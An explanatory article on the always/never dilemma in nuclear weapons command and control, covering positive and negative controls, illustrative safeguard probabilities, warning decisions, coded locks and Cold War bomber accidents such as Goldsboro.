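# The always/never dilemma in weapons command and control

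## What is the always/never dilemma?

The always/never dilemma is a problem in the command and control of nuclear weapons, meaning the arrangements by which a government decides to use such weapons, sends the order, and keeps anyone else from using them. A government that relies on nuclear weapons for deterrence wants them always to work when its leaders properly order their use and never to go off otherwise. Many measures that serve one aim hinder the other. Peter Feaver, who studies relations between civilian leaders and the military at Duke University, named the problem.

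Deterrence here means preventing an attack by making sure that the attacker would suffer unacceptable consequences. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a statement to the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Feaver (2017) described the always requirement as the need for high assurance that the country can present its adversaries with a credible nuclear strike capability even in the most dire scenarios. If a rival believed that a massive or clever first strike could leave the American arsenal unusable, it would have a powerful incentive to strike early in any crisis. Feaver distinguished failing safe from failing impotent. A bomb fails safe if it breaks down without exploding, while a command system fails impotent if it leaves the country unable to retaliate, which undermines deterrence.

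The never requirement is high assurance against any accidental or unauthorised use. Feaver argued that the country also needs this because a single detonation could start an escalation that threatens civilisation.

Scott Sagan, who wrote *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of organisations and nuclear accidents, thought that political authorities had asked the impossible of the US commands that held nuclear weapons. The blogger Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces his summary of the authorities' demands. The commands had to be ready at all times to strike a huge range of Soviet targets with almost no warning, and to be just as effective after a catastrophic nuclear attack on the United States as in an American first strike. They also had to prevent any serious weapon accident, accidental detonation or unauthorised use.

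Sagan credited the phrase to Feaver. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a 2017 chapter comparing nuclear and cyber weapons, Feaver and Geers trace the idea to Feaver's book *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). People inside the weapons programme speak of the "always/never rule", according to a note in *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's official handbook on nuclear matters.

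Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, used the phrase as the title of a 143-minute film about its own history, *Always/Never: The Quest for Safety, Control and Survivability*, which its filmmaker Dan Curry completed in 2010. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) recounts that the National Security Archive posted the whole film in December 2014, after its release under the Freedom of Information Act. Sandia's announcement, *Always/Never*, traces the title to policymakers' desire after the Second World War for weapons that would always work if called upon and would never detonate through accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malice. Neither the announcement nor the handbook mentions Feaver, and insiders may well have used the expression before he wrote about it.

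"Always" and "never" apply at more than one level. The Department of Defense applies them to the individual weapon, which must detonate on its intended target when the president authorises it and in no other circumstances. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) applies them to the whole system of sensors, command posts, radio links and crews, which has more than 250 components. This system matters because even a flawless warhead is no use for deterrence if the order to fire it never arrives. Sagan applied the two words to organisations.

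### Control, authority and ability

Specialists call the measures on the two sides of the dilemma positive and negative controls. Positive controls ensure that forces receive and carry out authorised orders. They include airborne command posts, duplicate communication links and constant crew training. Negative controls prevent use without an authorised order, through crew procedures for checking that an order is genuine, coded locks on the weapons, and the two-person rule, under which no one can act on a weapon alone. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, cites earlier work that treats reform of the system as adjusting the balance between the two.

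Military texts also use "positive control" in another sense. When the Department of Defense writes that weapons must be "safe, secure, and under positive control", it means custody, in which a responsible unit guards the weapon and governs access to it. This is much closer to negative control. Feaver and Geers use the phrase to mean political control when they write that civilian leaders insisted on keeping positive control of nuclear weapons. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) uses the sense that pairs with negative control, equating positive control with the assurance that nuclear weapons can always be used.

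A second distinction is between authority, which is permission to use a weapon, and ability, which is the physical means of doing so. A government can hand over either without the other. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), the last US commander with formal advance authority to use nuclear weapons appears to have lost it in 1992. Yet US submarine crews who had lost contact with the leadership still had the ability to launch their missiles, though not the authority, until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting a coded control device.

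The two-person rule affects only the ability to use a weapon. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains that the rule divides this ability among several people, which makes it more likely that a weapon is used only on a proper order. But the political scientist Vipin Narang, quoted by the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that all states cede the ability to use nuclear weapons at some point, whatever they do about authority, and that the question is when. Political leaders who keep the ability for as long as possible practise assertive control, while those who let commanders or crews hold it practise delegative control.

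### From decision to launch

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The National Security Council first wrote this down as policy in 1948. The president may consult advisers but has no legal duty to do so. Once the president has decided, the advisers must transmit and implement the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Using a nuclear weapon takes three steps: a decision by the president, an authenticated message, and action by the crews.

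Planners designed the decision step mainly for a surprise attack, in which, as Feaver told senators, "the military wakes up the president". Knight-Boyle describes the sequence. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines almost at once, and ground radars can confirm the launch about ten minutes after it happens. Warning teams judge how confident they are and pass the report upwards, and the president may hear of it within minutes of the launch. Whichever senior officials can be reached then join an emergency conference. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, would probably brief the president on the strike options. If the president wants to discuss using them, the duty officer at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon convenes a separate, formal decision conference.

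The always requirement fails at this step if the president is dead, out of contact or unable to give a valid order. After Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff removed his clothes and threw them away, along with the card carrying his nuclear codes, which the FBI later recovered from a hospital bin. The never requirement fails if the president acts on a false satellite warning before radars have had time to contradict it, or if someone without authority successfully impersonates the president.

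The command center then turns the president's choice into an Emergency Action Message, the coded order that goes to missile launch centers, submarines and bombers. If an attack destroys the command center or Strategic Command's operations center in Nebraska, aircraft can take over the work, and one type can launch land-based missiles directly. The "always" requirement fails if the message does not get through or arrives too damaged for crews to accept as genuine, and the "never" requirement fails if they accept a forgery. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, maintained that two members of a Minuteman missile crew could once have composed a complete and valid launch order that could be sent to the entire strategic missile force. Burr reports this among the points missing from Sandia's film. The claim rests on Blair's account alone, and no crew is known to have exploited the weakness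 he described.

Then the crews have to act. Missile and submarine crews cannot launch without a code sent from outside, and bomber crews need one to arm their weapons. Strategic Command estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid message and do everything necessary to commit a weapon. The Nautilus Institute found this estimate in an instruction of June 2020. People can fail as well as equipment. Feaver asked whether the "button pushers" would carry out their assignment, knowing what people now know about nuclear war, and whether officers trained to refuse illegal orders would recognise a valid nuclear order as legal. Crews can also fail in the opposite way, by firing without an order or by wrongly believing, in a confused situation, that they have permission.

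For decades engineers have been able to build a system with no people in the launch sequence. Feaver told the senators that every generation of strategic leaders had understood that this would be foolhardy. People add risks of their own, but they can also catch mistakes.

### Four kinds of failure

These breakdowns fall into four groups, and it helps to keep them apart because the remedies differ.

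A weapon may not work when the president orders its use. Engineers call the opposite reliability, which the Department of Defense defines as the probability that a weapon will perform as its design and the military's requirements intend. A lost message or an absent crew has the same effect as a faulty warhead.

An accidental detonation involves no decision to use the weapon. Fire, lightning or a plane crash might cause one. Before a weapon receives the signals that enable and arm it, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per weapon in a credible accident. For engineers, then, both "always" and "never" are probabilities. The department also distinguishes safety from reliability, since safety concerns how things fail. Designers do not expect a bomb to remain fully reliable after a crash,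 but they do expect it not to produce a nuclear explosion.

Unauthorised use is the deliberate firing of a weapon by someone who has no right to fire it, such as a thief, a rogue officer or an ally's pilot. Guards, codes, personnel screening and the two-person rule help prevent this, but fireproofing does not.

The remaining case is a valid order given in error. Suppose sensors report an attack that is not happening, the president believes the report and issues an authentic order to retaliate, the crews obey, and every warhead works. Whether this breaches the never requirement is disputed. It does not under the Department of Defense's wording, because the weapons detonated on their intended targets with the president's authority. Feaver's formula, "accidental or unauthorized", does not clearly cover it either. Davis, a former Pentagon official, considers that too narrow. He thinks a decision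 must be legitimate, rational and well informed as well as authorised, and he observes that most of the work on command systems has gone into carrying out whatever the president decides.

The dispute is about what the dilemma includes, since nobody in it considers a mistaken nuclear war tolerable. Feaver himself told the Senate that the human element would matter most in the end, and the first question he raised about it was whether the president would properly understand the options. But the definition affects where people look for solutions. A lock cannot stop a mistake by the person entitled to open it, whereas more time to deliberate or a second person's consent might. Both could also slow the retaliation that the always requirement is meant to guarantee.

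### Civilian control as a third demand

Both requirements refer to a proper order, but neither specifies who should be able to give one. Political leaders wanted nuclear weapons to be under the highest level of civilian control, far beyond what they expected for conventional arms. Feaver treats this as a third demand, which turns the dilemma into what Feaver and Geers call a trilemma.

This differs from the never requirement because a general who fires under authority that the president granted in advance has not acted without authorisation, yet the general has made the decision instead of an elected leader. The two might well choose differently. Feaver and Geers suggest that officers could feel pressure to use their weapons before losing them, or to use them to protect forces and territory, while civilians might prefer to accept a local defeat and keep the war from escalating.

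Civilian control can also conflict with the always requirement. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* summarises the American solution as presidential authority. This concentrates the decision in one civilian, but it also gives an enemy one person to kill. Spreading the decision among military commanders removes that weakness but gives up some civilian control. Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, faced this choice in June 1958, when he discussed letting commanders fire nuclear air defence weapons without asking him first. According to notes of the meeting, he recalled Clausewitz's teaching that war is a political act and that civil authorities will therefore seek to control it. He still agreed to the delegation, though reluctantly.

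## Why does meeting one demand make the other harder to meet?

Eisenhower's delegation removed a step between the commander and the weapon. This made air defence crews more likely to fire in time, but also more likely to fire when Eisenhower would have told them not to. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that every nuclear state faces this trade-off. If leaders give lower-level commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons, the response to an attack is faster, but fewer people have to agree before someone fires. If leaders supervise every stage themselves, unwanted use becomes less likely, but the response is slower and the arsenal is more vulnerable to an attack on the weapons or on the people who command them.

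Some simple probability shows where the conflict comes from, and also that it is less absolute than it looks.

### Safeguards in combination

A safeguard can be a coded lock, a radio link or an officer whose agreement is required. It can fail by staying closed when a proper order arrives, or by opening when no proper order exists. The probability that it opens when it should is r, and the probability that it opens when it should not is q. In this example, r is 0.99 and q is 0.01. The numbers here and in the other worked examples are illustrative and describe no real system.

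When two such safeguards are placed in series, both must open before anyone can use the weapon. If they fail independently, the probabilities multiply. A proper order gets through with probability r² = 0.99² = 0.9801, and improper use with probability q² = 0.01² = 0.0001. Improper use is a hundred times less likely than with one safeguard, but the share of proper orders that fail roughly doubles, from 1% to about 2%.

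Engineers can instead provide two routes, either of which is enough. A proper order fails only if both routes stay closed, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − r)², or 0.9999. But a single mistaken opening now allows improper use, and the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − q)², or 0.0199.

The US missile warning system uses both arrangements. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) examines the rules that US Strategic Command issued in 2011 for detecting missile launches and nuclear detonations ("NUDET"). For warning of an attack on North America, the command looks for confirmation from both satellites and ground radars, which makes it harder for a false alarm to get through. Communications use the opposite arrangement, sending the same report over several paths at once, including a fast link that would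 not survive an attack and a slower one that should. The receiving computer discards the duplicate.

With three safeguards, the weapon can be designed to become usable when any two open. A proper order then succeeds if exactly two open, which has probability 3r²(1 − r), or if all three open, which has probability r³. The sum is 3r² − 2r³, or about 0.9997. The same formula with q in place of r gives the probability that the weapon becomes usable without a proper order, about 0.0003. Both probabilities are better than with one safeguard, and this holds whenever r is between one half and one and q is between zero and one half. Requiring any three of five safeguards to open improves both further.

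| Arrangement (illustrative) | Opens when it should | Opens when it should not |
|---|---|---|
| One safeguard | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Two, both must open | 0.9801 | 0.0001 |
| Two, either is enough | 0.9999 | 0.0199 |
| Three, any one is enough | 0.999999 | 0.0297 |
| Three, any two must open | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| Three, all must open | 0.9703 | 0.000001 |
| Five, any three must open | 0.99999 | 0.00001 |

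A government that can pay for more or better safeguards can make its weapons both more dependable on a proper order and harder to use without one, so the conflict isn't logically necessary. In the three rows with three safeguards, however, the hardware is fixed and only the number of safeguards that must open changes. Each stricter rule prevents more improper use but also blocks more proper orders. When a government has spent all it is willing to spend and its engineers have run out of ideas, it can only change the rule, which makes one demand easier to meet and the other harder.

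Missile sensors allow both kinds of change. Strategic Command's rules describe the relationship between a sensor's ability to detect launches and its rate of anomalous reports as "adjustable", although the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated". Operators who set a sensor to react to fainter signals will miss fewer launches but raise more false alarms, which is a move along the trade-off. Adding a second satellite that watches the same area from another angle is an improvement, because the pair can locate and identify a missile better than one can. Hayes also found that the command plans to move along the trade-off as events unfold. At the sites that warn forces overseas, a peacetime operator must take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, to send a missile report. In a crisis or a war, the site commander may allow operators to send one with a single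 action.

### What spoils the arithmetic

Multiplying probabilities this way is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose one in ten of each safeguard's improper openings comes from a cause that opens all the safeguards at once, such as a fault in shared software. Two safeguards in series then allow improper use with a probability of about 0.0011 instead of 0.0001, and the two-out-of-three rule gives about 0.0012 instead of 0.0003. Adding more safeguards of the same sort barely helps, because the shared cause alone contributes 0.001.

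Davis recounts one such alarm, from 9 November 1979. At 3 a.m., Zbigniew Brzezinski, the US national security adviser, took a telephone call about a large-scale Soviet attack. The report came from NORAD, the US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America. A second call confirmed the attack, but in a third he learned that it was a false alarm, which Davis attributes to a software fault. The second call probably relied on the same faulty data and so was not an independent check. Davis wants the people who modernise the command system to care less about cost-effectiveness and more about redundancy and common-mode failures, in which one fault disables several components together. Sagan, however, argued that backup systems can themselves cause accidents. Separate organisations may also rely on the same evidence. In the United States, the same satellites and control station supply both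 regional and strategic warning, so a fault there could make both wrong.

People also disable safeguards. If a crew props open one of two locks to save time, the probability of improper use rises from 0.0001 back to 0.01, although the system officially still has two locks. Even a safeguard that everyone respects may do less than its designers hoped. Requiring an operator to press a button twice protects against a slip of the hand, but it doesn't stop an operator who wrongly believes that a launch is real.

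The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2023) requires that no two independent human errors or unauthorised acts be enough to authorise, arm or launch a nuclear weapon before authorised nuclear actions begin. The rule gives less protection against errors that are not independent, because several officers who trust the same false report can all make the same mistake.

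An enemy will try to lower r, the probability that a channel carries an order. Suppose that bombing and jamming reduce r to 0.3 for each of three communication channels. If crews need the order from two channels before they act, it succeeds with probability 0.216, so the two-out-of-three rule that served both demands well in peacetime is now worse than relying on one channel. If any one channel is enough, the order succeeds with probability 0.657. Designers who expect heavy losses will therefore want crews to accept an order from whichever channel survives. But a forged order might then also need only one channel, which makes the "never" demand harder to meet.

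The never requirement, more than the always requirement, becomes harder to meet over time. A country may send a proper launch order once in its history or not at all, but its weapons are exposed to accident and misuse every day. If the probability of a disaster is 1% a year, and each year is independent of the others, the probability of at least one disaster in 40 years is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. To keep the 40-year probability at 1%, a government would have to reduce the annual probability to about 1 in 4,000.

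### Acting on an uncertain warning

A leader who receives warning of an attack does not know whether the warning is true. Acting on a nonexistent threat is a false positive, and failing to act on a real one is a false negative. The leader must decide how sure to be before acting.

Let p be the probability that the threat is real, given everything the leader knows at that moment. Let C_fp be the net loss from a false positive, meaning how much worse things turn out if the leader acts on a false warning than if the leader waits. Let C_fn be the net loss from a false negative, meaning how much worse things turn out if the leader waits when the threat is real than if the leader acts. The expected loss from acting is (1 − p) × C_fp, and the expected loss from waiting is p × C_fn. Acting is the better choice when

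p × C_fn > (1 − p) × C_fp,

which rearranges to

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

If a false positive and a false negative are equally bad, the leader should act when the threat is more likely real than not. If a false positive is 99 times as bad, the leader should act only when more than 99% sure.

These are net losses. A nuclear attack is a catastrophe whatever the leader does, so C_fn includes only the harm that acting at once would have prevented. Suppose that C_fp is 100. If the country's missiles are safe in submarines and its leaders can give the order tomorrow, waiting loses little. C_fn might be 1, and the threshold is then 99%. If the missiles and command posts would be destroyed within minutes, C_fn might be 50, and the threshold drops to 67%. The leader now has reason to act on weaker evidence, even though the warning is no better. Making the force less vulnerable therefore improves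 the trade-off, because retaliation becomes more certain and the leader can be more cautious.

According to Davis, the most credible assessment in the mid-1980s was that the United States could retaliate with devastating force even after a Soviet first strike. Still, officials worried that in an extreme crisis military advisers would tell the president to launch under attack (before the Soviet warheads landed), because nobody could be certain that the command system would survive. The same reasoning favoured striking first if an attack seemed imminent.

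Davis thinks planners should now assume that a response to a surprise nuclear attack could wait for many hours. If he is right, C_fn in the formula is small, and a president should be almost certain that an attack is real before firing. But his claim depends on enough weapons, and someone entitled to command them, surviving those hours. He would still keep launch under attack as an option during an extreme alert.

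Time pressure also lowers the threshold. When half an hour remains, waiting five minutes for another sensor does little harm, so C_fn for that wait is small and the threshold is high. Near the deadline, waiting means losing the chance to act, so the threshold falls.

A leader who decides quickly also has poorer evidence. Suppose that before any alarm the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, and that a satellite detects a real attack with probability 0.99 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.01. After an alarm, p is only about 9%, because false alarms outnumber true ones by about ten to one. If an independent radar with the same error rates confirms the attack, p rises to about 91%. If the radar detects nothing, p falls back to 0.1%. If the leader must decide before the radar reports, p is still 9%, and under the formula acting is justified only if a false negative is more than ten times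 as bad as a false positive.

Strategic Command accepts different error rates for different warnings. Short-range missiles reach their targets quickly, and the main harm a false alarm does to troops in the region is probably to send them running for shelter needlessly. Commanders there have chosen what they call "assured" warning, in which they put speed first and accept more false reports. Warning that might lead to a nuclear decision has to be "unambiguous". Hayes considers this standard unrealistic because information in war is usually degraded. He also fears that regional alarms could now spread within minutes through the warning system, which is more centralised than it was in the 1980s.

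### How each side is measured

Strategic Command quantifies much of the always side with a measure called command and control procedures reliability, which is close to r for the whole chain between an order and a weapon. Timing starts when a command centre transmits the message and stops when the crew releases the weapon. The crew must receive, decode and authenticate the message and operate any coded locks, all within a time limit. According to Hayes's analysis of the measure for the Nautilus Institute, each military service chooses its own statistical method, subject to Strategic Command's approval, and reports the results every year. The values for deployed forces are secret.

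The figures for the missiles themselves come largely from rehearsals. Under Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E)* (2023), each missile squadron runs a monthly test in which crews send commands and queries to deployed missiles and record the responses. In simulated launches, crews go through the countdown without firing the missile, and testers score each missile as a success, a success with an anomaly, or a failure, meaning a fault that would have prevented the launch. These tests help produce the reliability estimates that Strategic Command uses in its war plans.

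The command uses the procedures figure to find deficiencies and trends, but leaves it out of those war-planning estimates. Hayes objects because the missile and its crew must both succeed, so their probabilities multiply. If, for illustration, a missile works with probability 0.90 and its crew receives and carries out the order with probability 0.85, the combined probability is 0.765. Radio links between missile sites and the aircraft that can launch the missiles receive separate grades, from green at 99% connectivity to red below 96%. Hayes found no rule for converting a worse grade into a lower procedures figure.

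Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, argued in 1987 that no single probability could usefully describe communications in a nuclear war. Aircraft move out of range, generators run out of fuel, explosions disturb the atmosphere, and links fail and perhaps recover, so any estimate depends on a long series of guesses. Hayes agrees, and fears that precise peacetime percentages could give a president false confidence that a nuclear war would go to plan. This is a good reason to distrust the figure as a forecast, but it could still be useful for finding a faulty radio or a badly trained crew, which is the purpose Strategic Command gives for it.

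The equivalent on the never side would be q, the probability that crews in the same chain act on a forged message or one that nobody should have sent. The planning calculation has no term for q because it assumes the order is valid.

Other official documents contain numbers for the never side, but like the numerical safety standards for warheads, these are limits for designers to meet, not success rates from trials. The Department of the Air Force requires the probability that faults cause an inadvertent programmed launch to be below one in a trillion per missile over the system's lifetime in normal conditions. For accidental ignition of the rocket motor, the limit is one in ten million. Engineers have to show by calculation that a design complies. Confirming the one-in-a-trillion limit by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about three trillion missile lifetimes without an inadvertent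 launch.

Deliberate misuse is even harder to quantify. The Air Force's list of limits gives "Not applicable" for authorisation, the function that coded locks control. Safety assessments of aircraft must assume that the authorisation device has already been activated. This assumption is prudent because it requires the other safety features to be adequate without the lock, but it means the assessments do not estimate how likely an improper unlocking is.

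Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), analysts study inadvertent and unauthorised launch separately. Studies of inadvertent launch usually trace the combinations of faults that could cause one, and they "may or may not be quantitative". Studies of unauthorised launch may also be purely qualitative. The department accepts that neither kind of launch can be ruled out completely.

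Some of this imbalance is unavoidable. Crews can rehearse a launch many times and count the successes, but they cannot run a realistic trial of every way a colleague might turn traitor. A clean record is also weak evidence. If the risk had stayed constant, eighty years without an unauthorised detonation would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an annual probability as high as 3.7%.

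Officials can come closer to measuring both errors in missile warning, because real launches are frequent. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift at Buckley Space Force Base, from which the United States runs its warning satellites. Strategic Command's rules define both false reports and missed launches as errors. For nuclear weapons themselves, the Department of Defense seeks the maximum safety, security and control "consistent with operational requirements". The always requirement therefore limits how far officials can pursue the never requirement, and without an estimate of q they cannot say how much risk that limit adds.

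## Could engineers build a bomb that met both demands?

The earliest American bombs were safe most of the time because they were incomplete. Crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserted it shortly before use, often in the aircraft on the way to the target. Until then, a crash could set off the bomb's chemical explosive but could not cause a nuclear explosion. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, call this the ultimate in safety, since the weapon did not exist until somebody put it together.

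Assembly took time, though, and a surprise attack might leave none. In the late 1950s the United States introduced sealed-pit weapons, in which the nuclear material sits permanently inside a shell of high explosive. These were ready at once, but preventing an accidental detonation now depended on switches and circuits. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk a "negligible factor". But a 1959 Sandia study described safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" for as long as the country wanted weapons at high readiness, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

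### Locks for the bombs in Europe

Late in 1960, members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured nuclear storage sites in Western Europe with Harold Agnew, a senior scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. At one airbase Agnew saw West German fighter-bombers armed with American nuclear bombs, over which the German pilots had virtual control. He asked the young American soldier on guard what he would do if the pilots ran out and began to take off without permission. The soldier was unsure. Agnew's advice, which Burr quotes from Sandia's film, was to "shoot at those things", meaning the bombs, "and don't worry about it".

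The story relies on what Agnew remembered many years later. If it is accurate, the last safeguard on those aircraft was one hesitant man with a gun, and using the gun would also have left the bombs unusable if a proper order had come soon after.

Sandia National Laboratories was already working on a better device, the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock in a nuclear weapon system that prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered PALs for American nuclear weapons in Europe. According to Sandia, his administration wanted greater assurance that nobody could use the weapons shared with allies without the president's consent. With a PAL, an ally's pilot can carry the bomb, but whoever holds the code controls whether it can be used.

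A PAL does not stop someone who has the code, and it can block a commander who was given authority in advance but lacks the code. It also does not protect against fire or lightning. In a letter of March 1967, W. J. Howard of Sandia warned that PALs might even make lightning more dangerous, because their wires gave electrical power a way into the warhead. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C [safety, security and control] at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) reprints the letter.

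Many commanders resisted the locks because they feared losing their independence, and because a lock might jam or a code fail to arrive in the middle of a war. Suppose a lock opens 999 times in 1,000 when someone enters the right code, but in wartime the code reaches only 90 of every 100 units. The probability that a unit can use its weapon is then 0.999 × 0.90, or about 0.90. Nearly all of the loss comes from missing codes, so a better lock would hardly help. Sending out the codes early in a crisis would help more, but it would give up much of the protection the locks provide.

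The locks also let the military spread its weapons more widely across Europe, because Washington kept control of a locked bomb wherever it was. Soviet forces would then find it harder to destroy or capture them all. Even so, installation was slow. In 1974 Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger found that various short-range nuclear weapons still had no PALs, and fitting them took another two years.

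### The Minuteman codes

The best-known dispute about coded locks concerns Minuteman, the land-based missile that entered service during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, claimed that Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had set the unlocking codes to zeros. The command reportedly did this because it feared the real codes would be unavailable when crews needed them.

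Blair (2015) restated the claim more precisely. He wrote that before 1977, crews had to set a panel in the underground launch centre to eight zeros before they turned their keys. The crews knew the number, and the missiles would not accept a launch command without it. The Air Force told Congress that "a code consisting of eight zeroes has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman.

Blair had been a Minuteman launch officer, and his account is specific, but the Air Force's denial is ambiguous. If it meant that no crew had ever unlocked a missile for war with that code, both statements could be true. If it meant that the panels held other numbers, one of the statements is wrong. Burr also reports that the missiles lacked locking codes until 1977, but his source was Blair, so this doesn't independently confirm Blair's account.

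If Blair is right, every crew knew the code, so the lock gave almost no protection against the crews themselves. That left the rule that several officers had to act together. The arrangement met the always requirement very well. Today, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*, the National Security Agency and Strategic Command supply the codes that enable and launch the missile.

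### Three bomber crashes

Accidents needed a different remedy, so from the late 1950s Sandia's engineers added sensors that let a missile warhead finish arming only after they detected the conditions of a launch. A real launch produces those conditions anyway, so the sensors could keep many handling mistakes from arming the warhead without giving the crew anything more to do. The engineers called them "goofproofers". According to the National Security Archive (2022), which draws on Stevens's history, Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

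This approach has a weakness with bombs, because a bomb that falls out of a disintegrating aircraft goes through much the same motions as one a crew drops on purpose. In the early 1960s, Strategic Air Command kept nuclear-armed B-52s in the air so that a surprise attack could not catch all its bombers on the ground.

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of one of these aircraft failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two Mk 39 hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each fell out as the plane broke up. The break-up pulled out the first bomb's safing pins, as a deliberate release would have. Its parachute opened, its high-voltage battery started, and it went through every step of the normal arming sequence except the arm/safe switch, which was on "safe". The bomb landed almost intact without exploding.

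The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The bomb broke apart when it hit the ground. The impact turned its arm/safe switch to "armed", but also damaged the electrical contacts needed for a detonation.

Robert McNamara, who had just become secretary of defense, later said that the country had avoided a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance". Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote in a 1969 memo quoted by KVPR (2013) that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. He concluded that the Mk 39 was not safe enough for airborne alert, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*.

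The switch on the first bomb worked as its designers intended, but the second bomb showed that a crash could move the same kind of switch, and the National Security Archive notes that switches of that kind had failed in other incidents too. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs had been reassured by the "four separate control mechanisms" that had to operate before a weapon could detonate. At Goldsboro the break-up of one aircraft operated several of the first bomb's safeguards together, so they were not independent.

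The investigators urged the Air Force to hurry a modification that removed the lanyards, the cords that had pulled out the pins. General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, had wanted to remove them two years earlier because he thought other arrangements would work better in operations. He had also written of finding "a point of balance" between safety and the need for reliability and quick reaction. In this case, there were reasons of both kinds to remove the lanyards. Bombers also acquired a second cockpit switch, separate from the arming control, so that another crew member had to confirm the intention to release a bomb. The switch added a safeguard, but the bomb now needed one more person and one more switch to work.

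On 17 January 1966, five years after Goldsboro, a B-52 carrying four bombs collided with a tanker during refuelling near Palomares in Spain. Searchers recovered one bomb on land and another from the sea. The high explosive in the other two detonated on impact and scattered radioactive material, but there was no nuclear explosion. Designers call a weapon one-point safe if an explosion starting at a single point in its high explosive produces no significant nuclear yield, and these two bombs behaved as a one-point-safe design should.

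On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed about seven miles from the runway at Thule in Greenland. Fire destroyed all four of its bombs and again spread radioactive contamination without a nuclear explosion. The Pentagon ended the flights only after this crash (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). Ending them made such accidents less likely but reduced the protection against surprise attack that the flights were meant to provide.

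### What counts as safe enough?

On 14 March 1968, less than two months after Thule, Carl Walske of the Department of Defense sent the Atomic Energy Commission a letter, reprinted by Stevens, that set the one-in-a-billion limit for normal conditions and the one-in-a-million limit for accidents. Thule cannot have been the origin of these standards, because work on them had begun in 1967 and Sandia had already proposed similar figures. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) shows that both limits were still in force four decades later.

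A Sandia history from 1987 describes the underlying aim as an annual risk of no more than one in a million for an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more. For 10,000 weapons, that is one in ten billion per weapon per year, or one in a billion over a ten-year life.

The never requirement applies in accidents as well as in normal conditions, but the always requirement applies mainly in normal conditions, since nobody expects a weapon to stay fully reliable after a fire or a crash. Because a bomb didn't have to work after a fire, engineers could design it to break in one.

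### Strong links and weak links

Earlier designers had simply assumed that solder would melt in a fire and open the circuits, or that a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud. When engineers tested burned parts, they found that charred wiring and circuit boards behaved unpredictably and could carry current towards the firing circuits. Sandia developed a new design in 1972, and weapons that used it began to enter the stockpile in 1977.

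The design begins with a barrier that keeps stray electricity and other energy away from the parts the weapon needs to detonate. A barrier that kept out all energy would make the weapon perfectly safe but useless, because some energy has to get in when the president orders its use.

Each opening in the barrier therefore has a strong link, a rugged mechanical switch that blocks energy even during shocks, fires and electrical disturbances. There are normally two in series, with different mechanisms so that one fault is less likely to defeat both. In the first generation, one responded to a signal of human intent and the other to the weapon's trajectory. Requiring both addresses the problem at Goldsboro, where falling alone had been enough to start the arming sequence.

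A strong link opens the path only after it receives a particular pattern of pulses, often 24 events of two kinds. A random sequence of that length would match with a probability of 1 in 2²⁴, or about one in 17 million. Stray current is not perfectly random, so engineers also avoid regular patterns that a fault might generate. Many strong links lock after a single wrong sequence. The pattern guards against accidental signals, and a separate PAL code keeps out people.

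No barrier survives everything, so the last element is a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails early in an accident. A common choice is the capacitor that stores energy for the detonators, made of materials that melt at a fairly low temperature. In an invented example, the capacitor fails permanently at 250 degrees and the strong link holds until 600. If the two heat up together, the weapon is disabled long before the strong link can let energy through. Designers don't need to predict how a fire will start or how fast it will spread, as long as the weak link fails first.

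That condition did not always hold in the first generation. Plummer and Greenwood report that the capacitor was sometimes too far from the strong link, so a local hot spot could damage the strong link before the capacitor failed. A later design holds a small explosive pellet out of line between the detonator and the main charge, and the pellet also serves as the weak link.

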